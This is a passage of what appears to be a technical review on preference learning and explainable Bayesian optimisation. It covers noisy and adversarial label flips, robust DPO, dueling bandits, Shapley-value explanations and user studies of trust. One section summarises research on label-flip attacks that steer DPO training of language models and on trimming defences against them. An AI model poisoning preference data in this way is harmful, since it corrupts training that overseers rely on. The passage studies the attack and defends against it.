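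| Flip rate | Chance that an answer names the better mixture | Answers needed, relative to no flips | Answers for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 1 | 27 |
| 10% | 62% | 1.6 | 45 |
| 30% | 56% | 6 | 185 |
| 45% | 51.5% | 100 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough | – |
| 60% | 47% | 25, if the learner knows the rate | The majority is usually wrong |

The multiplier is accurate for close comparisons like this one. On easy questions, where honest answers contain little noise, flips increase the number of answers needed by a larger factor. For a mixture that wins 80% of the time, a flip rate of 10% nearly doubles that number.

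If half the answers are flipped, they carry no information about the expert's preference. If more than half are flipped, additional answers make the learner more confident in the wrong mixture, unless it knows the flip rate and treats each answer as its opposite. The learner cannot tell from the answers alone whether most of them are flipped. A chemist who picks mixture A over mixture B 80% of the time, with 10% of answers flipped, produces the same data as one who picks B 80% of the time, with 90% flipped, because the learner sees A win 74% of the time in both cases. A method that uses only the answers must therefore assume that fewer than half of them are flipped.

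Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show how to correct for a known rate when training a language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the preferred one of two responses. It does so by minimising a loss L, which is high when the model favours the wrong response. The correction replaces L with

[(1 − ε) L(label as given) − ε L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

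Averaged over the flips, the true label's loss has a weight of [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1 and the reversed label's loss cancels out, so the average equals the loss that clean data would have given. The flips still add noise. For a simplified class of models with d parameters and n comparisons, the error is at most of the order of √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), so keeping the same error bound as with clean data takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, as in the table.

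The theory requires the flip rate to be below 50% and the learner to know it in advance. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune its value on held-out data. In their tests on film reviews and on conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, ordinary DPO's performance fell sharply at high flip rates, while the corrected version's declined less.

### An adversary with a limited number of flips

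An adversary who chooses which answers to flip does more damage than the same number of random flips. If A wins 65 of 100 comparisons, an adversary can reverse the majority by flipping 16 of those wins, which leaves A with 49. Flipping each answer at random with a probability of 16% would leave A with about 60.

Theorists study this case through dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) let the adversary see the chosen pair and the true answer before deciding whether to flip that answer. The adversary can flip at most C answers in total. Utility is again a weighted sum of d features.

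The RCDB algorithm gives less weight to answers about unfamiliar pairs, because those answers move the estimate most and so do the most damage if corrupted. With an uncertainty threshold of 0.1, an answer about a pair with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.2, while an answer about a pair with an uncertainty of 0.05 counts in full. The threshold is inversely proportional to C, so all C flips together can shift the estimate by at most a fixed amount. However, honest answers about unfamiliar pairs also count for less, which slows learning.

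The resulting regret is at most of the order of

(d√T + dC) / h

ignoring logarithms. Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in general, because for any algorithm there is a problem on which regret grows at least this fast. For the Bradley-Terry model, a refined version removes 1/h from the main term but not from the corruption term, since an adversary who sees each pair can save the flips for lopsided questions.

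Corruption starts to dominate this bound when the number of flipped answers, C, exceeds √T, where T is the total number of answers. This threshold is 10 flips in 100 answers, but only 100 in 10,000. The average regret still goes to zero as long as C grows more slowly than T, but the bound doesn't guarantee this if the adversary controls a fixed share of the answers, however small. Random flips are much less harmful, since any known flip rate below 50% only increases the number of answers needed.

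*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) explains why efficient learners are easy to fool in ordinary bandits, where the learner sees a numerical reward for one option at a time. An efficient learner soon stops trying an option that looks bad. In 10,000 rounds with a gap of 0.2 between two options, it tries the worse one only about 230 times, ignoring constants. An adversary who corrupts the early rounds can make the best option look worse, and the learner will then avoid it for a long time.

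RCDB requires C, the number of flipped answers, as an input, but no laboratory knows this number. The user can instead choose a tolerance. If C stays below the tolerance, the bound holds with the tolerance in place of C. If C is higher, regret may grow in proportion to T. A tolerance of √T leaves the long-run rate unchanged when no answers are flipped, and Di and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can keep that rate and also withstand many more than √T flips.

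*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) examines the same trade-off in a method that follows the slope of the utility by comparing nearby points. In the settings it analyses, the method's regret can grow at least as fast as T^0.75 even when every answer is honest, compared with √T for RCDB.

When there are only a few options, features are unnecessary and each flip can add much less regret. A 2021 algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues has a corruption term of K²C/Δ for K options and C flips, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and a rival. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) reduces this term to C. With ten options and a gap of 0.1, a flip can then add up to one unit of regret instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

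*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) adds two complications that matter for human experts. Answers may arrive late, and some relevant features may become visible only after the choice, like the temperature of a delivered meal. The regret is of order d(√T + C + D), where D is the average delay if delays are random and the square root of the total delay if an adversary sets them. If 1,000 answers each arrive ten rounds late, D is 10 in the random case and 100 in the adversarial case, compared with a √T of about 32. Oh also proves lower bounds for the setting without late-appearing features, which show that the regret caused by corruption is unavoidable here too.

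### Corrupted preferences in language-model training

A language model usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons that people have already made. The learner cannot get more information about a suspicious label, so it must limit the effect of wrong labels using the data it has.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study an attacker who flips at most K labels to steer DPO towards a chosen model. They analyse a simplified model that scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping a label then changes the training signal by an amount that depends only on how different the two responses' features are, not on which response was labelled as preferred or how far training has progressed. The defender can therefore calculate in advance how much harm each flip could do, without knowing which labels are false.

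One defence, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons that could do the most harm. A softer version keeps every comparison but gives the riskiest ones less influence. Like RCDB's weights, both discount the answers that could change the model most.

The guarantee limits how far the training signal can drift from its value on clean, complete data. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, of which at most 100 are flipped. The 100 riskiest comparisons could shift the signal by an average of 1 unit each, and the next riskiest by 0.5. After trimming, the surviving flips can shift the average signal by at most 0.005. But discarding 100 comparisons also loses correct information, and the general bound allows another 0.015 for this loss, for a total of 0.020. Without trimming, the worst attack shifts the average signal by only 0.010.

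This also holds beyond the example. The general bound for Trim-K adds to the whole worst-case shift for undefended training, so it can never show that trimming helps. Trimming helps if the removed comparisons resemble the rest, because little information from the unflipped comparisons is lost. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem does not rank the methods. In their experiments on three preference datasets, trimming helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-impact comparisons. Their tests beyond the simplified model cover only small networks.

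The guarantees also depend on how well the data cover the possible choices. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) considers an attacker who corrupts a fixed fraction of the data. In related problems with numerical rewards, the best possible error is proportional to that fraction. With weaker coverage, existing guarantees for learning from preferences bound the error in proportion to the fraction's square root. If 1% of the data is corrupt, the square root is 10%, so weaker coverage can make the effect of the corruption ten times as large.

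### What verified answers add

Some answers can be checked even when the objective is a preference. A designer could let someone wear a device for a week before asking them again, or replace a quick online question with a careful interview. With even a few such checks, the designer can determine whether most answers are honest, which is impossible from unverified answers alone, however many there are.

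Suppose 30% of the quick answers are wrong. If the learner checks 15 of them against the trusted version, there is about a 95% chance that most will match, which would show that the learner should take the quick answers as given rather than reverse them. If 45% are wrong, the same 95% chance requires about 270 checks. The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, so the learner can check any of them.

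The task is harder if the checks are useful only in certain situations. In *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback*, Wu (2026) considers a learner that chooses among configurations of an AI system. After each choice, it sees an easily obtained diagnostic, such as the category of the user's request, and decides whether to spend resources on a trusted verdict. The verdicts distinguish good configurations from bad ones only in some categories. The learner doesn't know which categories these are, but it has a list of candidate sets, one of which is correct.

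In Wu's main example, the number of verdicts needed grows like

d τ / Δ²

d is the number of independent directions in which configurations can differ, and Δ is how far a useful verdict's chance of success is from 50% under the best configuration. τ measures how thinly the learner must spread its checks to reach every candidate set. If exactly one of four equally common categories is useful, τ is 4.

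When d is 3 and Δ is 0.2, the lower bound shows that 14 verdicts are too few. With that many, the learner's average shortfall can remain at least half the best configuration's advantage over a neutral one, however long the search runs and however well the learner chooses its checks. The corresponding upper bound guarantees near-certain success in a search of 10,000 rounds, but requires about 7,800 verdicts. The number of verdicts grows in the same way in both bounds, but is more than 500 times larger in the upper bound.

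If the diagnostic is so detailed that its values hardly ever repeat, the number grows with τ² instead of τ, and a check gives almost no information about where the next one would be useful.

In Wu's simulations, a heuristic that learned where verdicts were informative had 34% to 56% of the regret of one that ignored this, depending on the number of checks allowed. The algorithm with the proven guarantee had more than twice the heuristic's cumulative regret. Most of the benefit in these simulations depended on knowing the candidate sets exactly. On JudgeBench, a set of tasks for testing AI judges, the learner had to estimate these sets and the configurations' effects from 144 labelled cases. Its regret was then 12 to 16 times that of a simple method that used verified feedback uniformly.

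### Separating one expert's influence from another's

Answers from several experts may not be independent evidence. In a meeting, a junior chemist may raise a hand for the mixture that the head of the laboratory favours. In *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus*, Adachi, Chau and colleagues (2025) model this influence by treating each person's public utility as a weighted average of everyone's private utilities.

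In one of their examples, an influential person gives a weight of 0.9 to their own view and 0.1 to a follower's, while the follower gives 0.6 to the influential person's view and 0.4 to their own. Suppose the influential person is a chemist who privately rates mixture A above B by 1.0, and the follower privately rates B above A by 1.4.

| | Private advantage of A | Public advantage of A | Chance of voting for A in private | Chance of voting for A in public |
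|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential chemist | 1.0 | 0.76 | 73% | 68% |
| Follower | −1.4 | 0.04 | 20% | 51% |
| Average | −0.2 | 0.40 | | |

The average private utility is higher for B, but both chemists lean towards A in public, so more public votes would only confirm the wrong choice. Adachi and colleagues prove that no rule for combining utilities always gives the same choice from public utilities as from private ones, unless everyone agrees on the best option.

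If the weights are known, private advantages can be calculated from public ones. In the example, the follower's private advantage is 3 times their public advantage minus 2 times the influential chemist's, or 3 × 0.04 − 2 × 0.76 = −1.4. This calculation also magnifies errors, so a mistake of 0.1 in the follower's public advantage becomes 0.3 in the private one. If the follower only copied the influential chemist, the follower's own view could not be recovered, because it would have no effect on the public votes.

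Social Bayesian Optimisation (SBO) learns the weights by collecting a public vote on every pair and adding a private vote, for example in a one-to-one interview, when its estimate for that pair is too uncertain. After n private votes, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), and the error in the utilities shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/4). Sixteen times as many private votes therefore cut the error in the weights to a quarter and the error in the utilities to a half. Once SBO has learned the weights, it can rely mostly on public votes.

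With the default settings, the number of private votes grows like √T, multiplied by powers of log T. Ignoring the logarithms, 1,000 public votes would need about 32 private ones, but including them raises the bound for a squared-exponential kernel above 1,000 even for a single variable, so the bound doesn't guarantee any saving when T is 1,000. In experiments, however, on tasks such as agreeing on a room temperature or planning a trip, SBO used fewer private votes than every other method tested except a version given the weights in advance.

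SBO treats every difference between private and public views as distortion, although Adachi and colleagues note that influence can also correct a confused voter. If a follower changes their vote after hearing a good argument about solvents, SBO would remove that improvement. It also takes private votes as the truth. If both chemists learned the same mistaken theory from the same textbook, their private and public votes would agree, and neither would reveal the error.

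## Explaining each proposed trial

The methods described so far pass information from the expert to the optimiser. An expert who has to accept a trial, reject it or choose between two also needs information from the optimiser. A chemist, for example, can judge little from a list of quantities alone, and may want to know which ingredient made a recipe attractive, whether the optimiser chose it because the predicted result is good or because few similar recipes have been tested, and how it differs from the alternative.

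### Dividing a score among the inputs

Several explanation methods use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the proposal's score minus the average score over the search space.

Suppose a recipe has two inputs, salt and solvent, and the average UCB score over all recipes is 1.0. With the salt fixed at its proposed level, the average over all solvents is 2.0. With only the solvent fixed, the average is 1.2. The proposal itself, with both fixed, scores 2.6.

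Fixing the salt raises the score by 1.0 if it is done before fixing the solvent and by 1.4 if it is done after. The salt's Shapley value is the average of these, 1.2. Fixing the solvent raises the score by 0.2 if it is done first and by 0.6 if it is done second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The two values add up to the total rise of 1.6.

With d inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − 1 − |S|)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

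where the sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the average score with the inputs in S fixed. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The values always add up to the full rise. An input that never changes the score gets zero, and two inputs with identical effects get equal values. If a score is the sum of two parts, each input's value is the sum of its values for the parts.

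### Separating exploitation from exploration

*Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) introduces ShapleyBO, which relies on this last property. Since UCB is a sum of this kind, each input's credit splits into a part for the predicted result and a part for the uncertainty. The table shows one way the scores in the example could arise, with κ = 2.

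| Inputs fixed at their proposed values | Mean | Standard deviation | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Salt | 1.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Solvent | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.6 |

The salt's contribution of 1.2 comes entirely from the mean. The solvent lowers the mean by 0.2 but raises the standard deviation by 0.3, which adds 0.6 to the score. The optimiser therefore chose the salt level because the predicted result is good, and the solvent because its effect is uncertain. A chemist who already knows that this solvent performs badly has a good reason to object.

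Rodemann and colleagues checked the method on functions whose structure they knew. In one function of two variables, the first controlled nearly all the measurement noise, while the second had more effect on the objective. The acquisition function rewarded settings with low noise. On average over 30 searches of 60 trials each, the method credited the first variable with 87 points for avoiding noise and 48 for improving the mean, and the second with almost nothing for avoiding noise and 158 for improving the mean. These scores match the function's structure, although 60 trials is a lot for two variables.

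The same team turned the explanation into a rule for when to intervene, and tested it with simulated users of an exosuit, a wearable device that supports the back. One setting controls how much the suit assists with lifting, and the other how much it assists with lowering. The simulated user accepts a proposal if the ratio of the two settings' contributions to the mean is within a factor of two of the average ratio in the user's own proposals. If that average is 3, the user accepts ratios between 1.5 and 6. In the electrolyte example, the salt contributes 1.2 and the solvent −0.2, a ratio of −6, so a user with any positive average would reject the recipe. The rule uses only the mean, so it can reject a proposal because one input's value was chosen for exploration.

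### What CoExBO shows the expert

CoExBO displays maps of the mean and standard deviation of both the surrogate and the preference model. Since a map has only two axes, the system picks the two inputs with the largest Shapley values, averaged over both candidates. Adachi and colleagues set the range by doubling the size of the rectangle that encloses the two candidates and the best trial so far, so a promising region further away does not appear.

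Bar charts next to the maps show each input's Shapley values for the surrogate's mean, standard deviation and UCB at both candidates. The two candidates share a baseline, so the differences between their bars should add up to the difference between their scores. The bars describe only the surrogate, so the expert can see the influence of their own earlier answers only on the maps.

In one example from the battery study, the plain UCB candidate had the higher total score, but more of the preference-adjusted candidate's score came from the lithium salt, which Adachi and colleagues consider more consistent with chemistry. That is a weak reason to choose a recipe, because the predicted conductivity of a poor recipe can also depend mainly on its salt.

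After the trial, CoExBO updates the surrogate and estimates the probability that the expert chose the better setting. Suppose the updated surrogate predicts that the chosen setting is better by 0.7 mS/cm, with a standard deviation of 1.0 for the difference and measurement noise of 0.3. The probability is Φ(0.7/√(1.0² + 0.3²)), or about 75%. CoExBO displays the probability with a margin of uncertainty and a short comment. In the paper's illustration, the estimate is 0.761 ± 0.201, and the comment says that the user probably made the right decision.

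This feedback is only as reliable as the surrogate's prediction for the untested candidate. It also defines the right choice as the setting with the higher value, so an exploratory trial that gives a poor result but rules out a large region would count as a mistake.

### Why CoExBO explains an upper bound

The bars for UCB explain an approximation of UCB. Shapley values require the average score over the inputs that remain free, which includes an average of standard deviations. That average has no simple formula here because each standard deviation is the square root of a variance. CoExBO instead uses the square root of the average variance, which is never smaller than the true average. For two equally likely settings with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0, the true average is 0.60 and the substitute is 0.72.

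The substitute gives an upper bound on the average UCB, and Adachi and colleagues say they chose it for computational reasons. But their formula for it also includes the covariances between settings, so it measures the uncertainty of the average prediction, which is smaller. If the errors at the two settings are independent, the formula gives 0.51, which is below the true average. The bars are therefore best read as an approximation to UCB.

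### Comparing two candidates locally

Shapley values compare a proposal with the average setting, but an expert choosing between two candidates wants to know how they differ from each other. The choice is harder when each candidate has several outcomes, such as conductivity, cost and safety. *Comparative Explanations* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2025) introduces MOLONE, a method for this situation that explains outcomes as well as inputs.

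MOLONE samples settings in a small sphere around each candidate. One model predicts their outcomes, and a preference model predicts how much the user would like those outcomes. The method then measures how sensitive the outcomes are to each input, and how sensitive the preference is to each outcome. Inputs and outcomes with more influence near candidate A than near candidate B go into the "why" column of a table for A, and those with less go into the "why not" column. The table includes no recommendation, so that the user keeps weighing the arguments.

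Chakraborty and colleagues tested the scores with an automated chooser that always picked the candidate with the higher importance on the outcomes that mattered. Over 32 comparisons on three standard problems, it did about as well as one given the true utility. Its choices improved as the models received more data.

High sensitivity does not mean that a recipe is good, though. Near the best salt concentration, conductivity barely changes with salt, so salt would have low importance for an excellent recipe, and MOLONE could list it as a reason against that recipe. Far from the best concentration, where conductivity changes steeply with salt, salt would count as a reason in favour. A chemist needs to read the columns as a guide to what matters near each candidate, and check the predicted values separately.

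### Tuning rules after the search

Some engineers only use the result of the search, for example to tune a vehicle, and need to know how far they can move each setting without losing performance. *Explainable Bayesian Optimization* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2024) introduces TNTRules ("Tune-No-Tune Rules") to provide these ranges.

The trials are a poor basis for such rules because there are few of them and most lie near the optimum. TNTRules instead draws settings evenly from the whole space and records the surrogate's mean and standard deviation at each. It groups similar settings, merging groups only while the spread of their predicted values stays below a threshold, and turns each group into a rule. For example, one group might have salt from 0.9 to 1.2 mol/kg, predicted means from 12.0 to 12.6 mS/cm and a standard deviation of 0.2 at every setting. Its rule would be that if salt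 is between 0.9 and 1.2, conductivity is between 11.6 and 13.0.

The method scores each rule, giving half the weight to how likely its region is to contain an optimum, and discards rules with low scores. It then uses a sensitivity analysis to turn a rule into advice. In one example, for a small neural network, the advice was to leave the optimiser, activation function, number of neurons and stopping patience unchanged, try a batch size other than 64, and adjust the number of training passes between 19 and 49.

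Chakraborty and colleagues measure faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and the model it describes. They draw random settings from each rule's region and calculate the share for which the surrogate's prediction falls within the rule's range. This score was between 81% and 100% on six neural-network tuning tasks. On five test functions with two variables, they could also check the rules against the true function, and the score was at least 98%.

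A rule can score high because it is vague. For example, "Conductivity is between 0 and 20" would always be correct but useless. The number of rules also matters. TNTRules needed between 3 and 23 on the tuning tasks, usually far fewer than the methods it was compared with. A later user study, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), also covers the algorithm.

### What would have to change

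A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. In the earlier salt example, the optimiser would have chosen 1.1 mol/kg over 1.6 if κ had been below about 1.2, or if the predicted conductivity at 1.1 had been more than 1.04 mS/cm higher. A chemist can see from this that the optimiser chose 1.6 in order to explore, and can judge whether the surrogate's prediction at 1.1 is too low by that much.

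*CF-OPT* (2024) starts from the decision an expert would usually make and searches for circumstances in which that decision would be at least as good as the system's. The paper warns that a naive search produces adversarial examples, contrived inputs that change a model's output for no meaningful reason. The smallest change can also be impractical. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) notes that the standard definition of the closest counterfactual ignores whether a change is plausible or feasible.

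*Counterfactual User Guidance for Improving Transparent Hyperparameter Tuning* (Manai, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to training classifiers. A user fixes practical limits, such as how much labelled data is available or how fast the model must be, and asks which other settings would reach a target F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The system answers using a surrogate that it fits to the log of a finished search.

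The team then retrained the classifier with the suggested settings to check the answers. The table compares the average predicted F1 with the average F1 after retraining for two programs that generate counterfactuals, DiCE and CFNOW. The fit is the share of variation in held-out results that the surrogate explained.

| Dataset | Surrogate's fit | DiCE: predicted, then actual | CFNOW: predicted, then actual |
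|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 92% | 0.72, 0.72 | 0.64, 0.72 |
| Bank marketing | 70% | 0.67, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.39 |
| Phishing websites | 43% | 0.64, 0.94 | 0.49, 0.93 |
| Breast cancer | 40% | 0.46, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.00 |

The predictions were accurate only for DiCE on the income data, where the surrogate fitted best. Even there, the correlation between predicted and actual scores across 16 suggestions in a case study was only about 0.5. Elsewhere, most results that differed from the predictions were better than predicted, but CFNOW's suggestions for the cancer data produced a useless classifier. Manai and colleagues attribute the poor fits partly to the logs, in which many results were close to either the maximum or zero. These logs held between 4,421 and 11,077 trials, so predictions from a surrogate based on 40 laboratory trials should be treated with even more caution.

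### Computing cost and timing

| Method | When it explains | What it explains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoExBO | Before and after each trial | Two candidates and the expert's choice | A formula for every set of inputs |
| ShapleyBO | Before each trial | One proposal | Predictions at many random settings |
| MOLONE | At each comparison | How two candidates differ | Predictions around both candidates |
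| TNTRules | After the search | Regions with good settings | Predictions across the space and repeated clustering |
| Manai and colleagues' counterfactuals | After the search | Changes to one configuration | A large log of trials, then retraining |

Exact Shapley values require the average score for every set of inputs. The number of sets grows from 8 for three inputs to more than a million for 20, so ShapleyBO estimates the values from random orderings and random replacement settings. It stops sampling when the error in the total is smaller than the smallest gap between two inputs' values. In the first example, the gap is 0.8, so an estimated total of 1.7 instead of 1.6 would be close enough. This check can miss errors that cancel out. If the estimate for salt were 0.5 too low and the one for solvent 0.5 too high, the total would be right but the ranking would be wrong.

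This computing time hardly matters to a laboratory. In the battery study, CoExBO's explanations added negligible time to the selection of each trial. Checking an explanation by experiment takes longer. Manai and colleagues retrained each of their 16 suggestions five times, for a total of 80 runs, nearly twice as many as in Dave and colleagues' whole electrolyte campaign.

Timing limits what an explanation can achieve. TNTRules can show an engineer which settings are safe to adjust, but its explanations come too late to prevent wasted trials. CoExBO, ShapleyBO and MOLONE can influence the next trial, but they depend on the current surrogate, which is least reliable at the start.

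### How a faithful explanation can mislead

All these methods explain a model, and an explanation that describes the model perfectly can still be wrong about the chemistry. In the salt example, the surrogate's mean peaked at exactly 1.0 mol/kg only because the laboratory happened to test that setting and got a single good result. It would be faithful to the model to explain that a salt level of 1.0 mol/kg raises the predicted conductivity, but this might mislead a chemist into thinking that the actual conductivity peaks there.

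Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose conductivity depends only on salt, but an additive always rises and falls with it. Half the recipes are high in salt and score 1, and the rest are low in salt and score 0. The optimiser proposes a recipe high in both ingredients. ShapleyBO draws the missing inputs independently, so the level of additive gives no information about the salt. Salt gets the full credit of 0.5 and the additive gets none. CoExBO averages over recipes that resemble the known part of the proposal. If the additive is high, the salt must be high too, so salt and the additive get 0.25 each.

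The independent method gives the right answer here only if the surrogate is right about recipes with high salt and low additive, which the laboratory has never made. If a mixture's solvent fractions must add up to 100%, some of the recipes this method relies on cannot exist. The conditional method stays closer to real recipes but can give credit to an ingredient with no effect. CoExBO also uses past trials to estimate how inputs are related, so a correlation may only reflect where the optimiser searched.

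The kernel, the noise level and the random seed can change an explanation too. In a later version of the ShapleyBO paper, *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration For Exosuit Personalization*, Rodemann and colleagues leave the stability of the attributions under such changes to future work. A laboratory can run a simple stability test by refitting the surrogate without one of the trials. If a different ingredient then ranks as most important, the explanation reflects that trial more than the chemistry.

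Adachi and colleagues noticed that experts tended to expect an "oracle" that understood the whole scientific process. They stress that a method cannot be an oracle when it works with so little data. But they also say that Shapley values give accurate rankings of importance that update experts' knowledge. The rankings can be accurate about the surrogate, but whether they hold for the electrolyte depends on how well the surrogate fits.

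HL-MBO, the fusion system, shows physicists Shapley values alongside LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the predictions near a setting. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, the two methods can identify different inputs as important, which gives experts complementary views. But both describe the same network, so both can reflect a pattern that it learned wrongly from simulations.

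The physicists also checked whether the attributions matched known physical sensitivities before accepting or overriding a proposed shot. This check catches errors in the model only where the expert's knowledge is correct. The experts in COBOL's battery study who were wrong about particle size would have rejected an accurate explanation if they had used it.

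## How explanations affect trust and decisions

An explanation may lead an expert to trust the optimiser more, pick better trials, or recognise bad proposals. These effects do not always occur together, so researchers need to measure each one separately.

### Trust, accuracy and calibrated reliance

Questionnaires measure stated trust. Accuracy is the share of choices in which the expert picks the better option. Calibrated reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so measuring it requires cases of both kinds.

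| | Expert follows the advice | Expert overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Good decision | Under-reliance |
| System is wrong | Over-reliance | Good decision |

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot show why decisions improved. Suppose a system recommends one of two recipes and is right 75 times out of 100. A chemist who accepts 80% of its advice, regardless of quality, makes 65 right choices. With explanations, the chemist might accept everything, which gives 75 right choices but catches none of the system's errors. Or the chemist might still accept 80% of the good advice but override 60% of the bad, which also gives 75.

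The difference matters when the system gets worse. If it is right only 40 times out of 100, the chemist who accepts everything makes 40 right choices and the more discerning one makes 68.

People's stated trust in a system is an even less reliable guide to their decisions. A chemist who trusts a system may still check every proposal, and one who distrusts it may accept its proposals because they are tired. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, therefore measured both how often participants used the system's predictions and how much they said they trusted it.

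### CoExBO's battery study

Adachi and colleagues asked four battery researchers to use CoExBO on two electrolyte problems, with and without its explanation features. One was the standard carbonate mixture, the other a version with methyl acetate, which none of the four knew. Both problems had the amount of salt and two solvent ratios as variables. The trials were simulated using functions fitted to published conductivity measurements with added noise, so it was possible to know which of two candidates was really better.

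CoExBO sped up the search on both electrolytes even without explanations. With explanations, the participants picked the better candidate more often and the search was faster still. This full version beat eight alternatives, including manual search and CoExBO without explanations. Adachi and colleagues plot the accuracy and convergence results but do not give exact percentages.

The supplement shows that accuracy stayed fairly stable during the search when the expert had explanations, but fluctuated widely without them, especially in later rounds. Adachi and colleagues attribute this to the two candidates becoming more similar, and suggest that Shapley values help the expert notice small differences.

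Some of the fluctuation may be chance. Each point in the plots averages about 12 choices, from four people over three consecutive trials. If people choose correctly 70% of the time, an average of 12 independent choices has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Since late choices between nearly identical recipes matter little, any speed-up from better choices probably came mostly from earlier rounds.

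The comparison has two further weaknesses. The explanation features included the message after each trial that estimated whether the expert had chosen correctly, so the improvement may have come from this feedback and not from the maps or Shapley values. Adachi and colleagues do not report the order of the two conditions. A participant who had already completed a 40-trial search on an electrolyte would know roughly where its conductivity peaked, which would make a second search on it easier.

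The study measured the accuracy of choices and the speed of the search. Adachi and colleagues present trust as a main purpose of the explanations, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports a trust questionnaire. The study provides some evidence that CoExBO's explanations and feedback improved choices, but does not show whether participants trusted the system more.

### Two participants with opposite habits

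One participant initially relied heavily on the optimiser's suggestions. Adachi and colleagues describe this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough scrutiny. They cite earlier research in which explaining the process and holding people accountable for their accuracy reduced this bias, and say that CoExBO does both. But they do not report how often this participant accepted the worse candidate, or whether that changed during the search, so the case does not show that explanations reduced the bias.

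The other participant kept following personal preference even as the surrogate improved, which risks under-reliance. If explanations made everyone trust the optimiser more, they would help this participant but worsen the first participant's problem. The group's average trust score could rise whether the added trust helped or harmed.

Explanations added almost no time to each selection, even though they gave participants more to read. They may have made decisions easier, or participants may not have read them closely.

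### The egg-cooking study

A much larger study, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, recruited 213 people online to adjust an imaginary egg-cooking machine with six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. A formula converted the settings into a cooking time, and participants aimed for a perfect soft-boiled egg, which required between 4 minutes 20 seconds and 4 minutes 45 seconds.

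For each egg, an optimiser recommended settings, some of which needed correction. Participants had up to five attempts per egg and learned after each one whether the egg was undercooked, overcooked or perfect. Everyone first cooked three eggs without explanations, then three different eggs with explanations.

The explanations listed which settings to leave alone and gave ranges for the others. Each participant saw one of three formats: a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. Each group had 71 people.

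| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 185 of 639 (29%) | 344 of 639 (54%) |
| "I understood the recommendations" (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| "I understood how the machine works" (1–5) | 3.12 | 3.70 |
| Trust score (19–95) | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 64.8 | 58.6 |

The paper also gives average success rates per person of 32% and 59%. Everyone cooked the same number of eggs, so these should be 29% and 54%, but the relative improvement is almost the same either way.

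Success nearly doubled, but stated trust barely changed. The trust score is the sum of participants' ratings of 19 statements, each from 1 to 5, so a rise of 2.6 points is about 0.14 points per statement. The rise is only about a quarter of the standard deviation between participants.

Judging by the averages for each part of the questionnaire, about half of this rise came from statements about familiarity with similar systems and general willingness to trust automation. An explanation of an egg cooker should have little effect on either, so some of the rise may reflect practice or answering the same questions twice. The researchers also acknowledge that participants may have reported more understanding and confidence because they had cooked more eggs successfully.

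### What improved the eggs

The unexplained block always came first, so practice could also explain some of the higher success rate. By the second block, participants had cooked a training egg and three others, with feedback after every attempt. The researchers randomised the eggs and never repeated one, so participants couldn't reuse a remembered answer, but they could still learn how the sliders affected cooking time. A group that cooked all six eggs without explanations would have shown how much improvement came from practice alone.

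The explanations also contained much of the answer. For the ostrich egg, the sliders allowed a yolk-to-white ratio from 0.4 to 1, an egg temperature from 0 to 35°C and a yolk temperature from 60 to 90°C. The explanation narrowed these to 0.6–0.7, 32–34°C and 61–62°C, about 1/3,000 of the original space. The target values were at the edges of these ranges, so participants still had to adjust the settings.

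The text version gave little more than instructions to keep some settings steady and adjust others within the given ranges. Participants could follow it without understanding the reasons for the optimiser's recommendations. The study is therefore good evidence that accurate tuning ranges help people, but weaker evidence that knowing the reasons for a recommendation helps them.

The comparison between formats is more reliable in one respect, because the researchers assigned people to formats at random. They found no significant difference in success, number of attempts, trust or mental load, but this does not show that the formats work equally well. With 71 people per group, a comparison of two formats has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in success rate only if the difference is about 15 percentage points or more, so a smaller but useful difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

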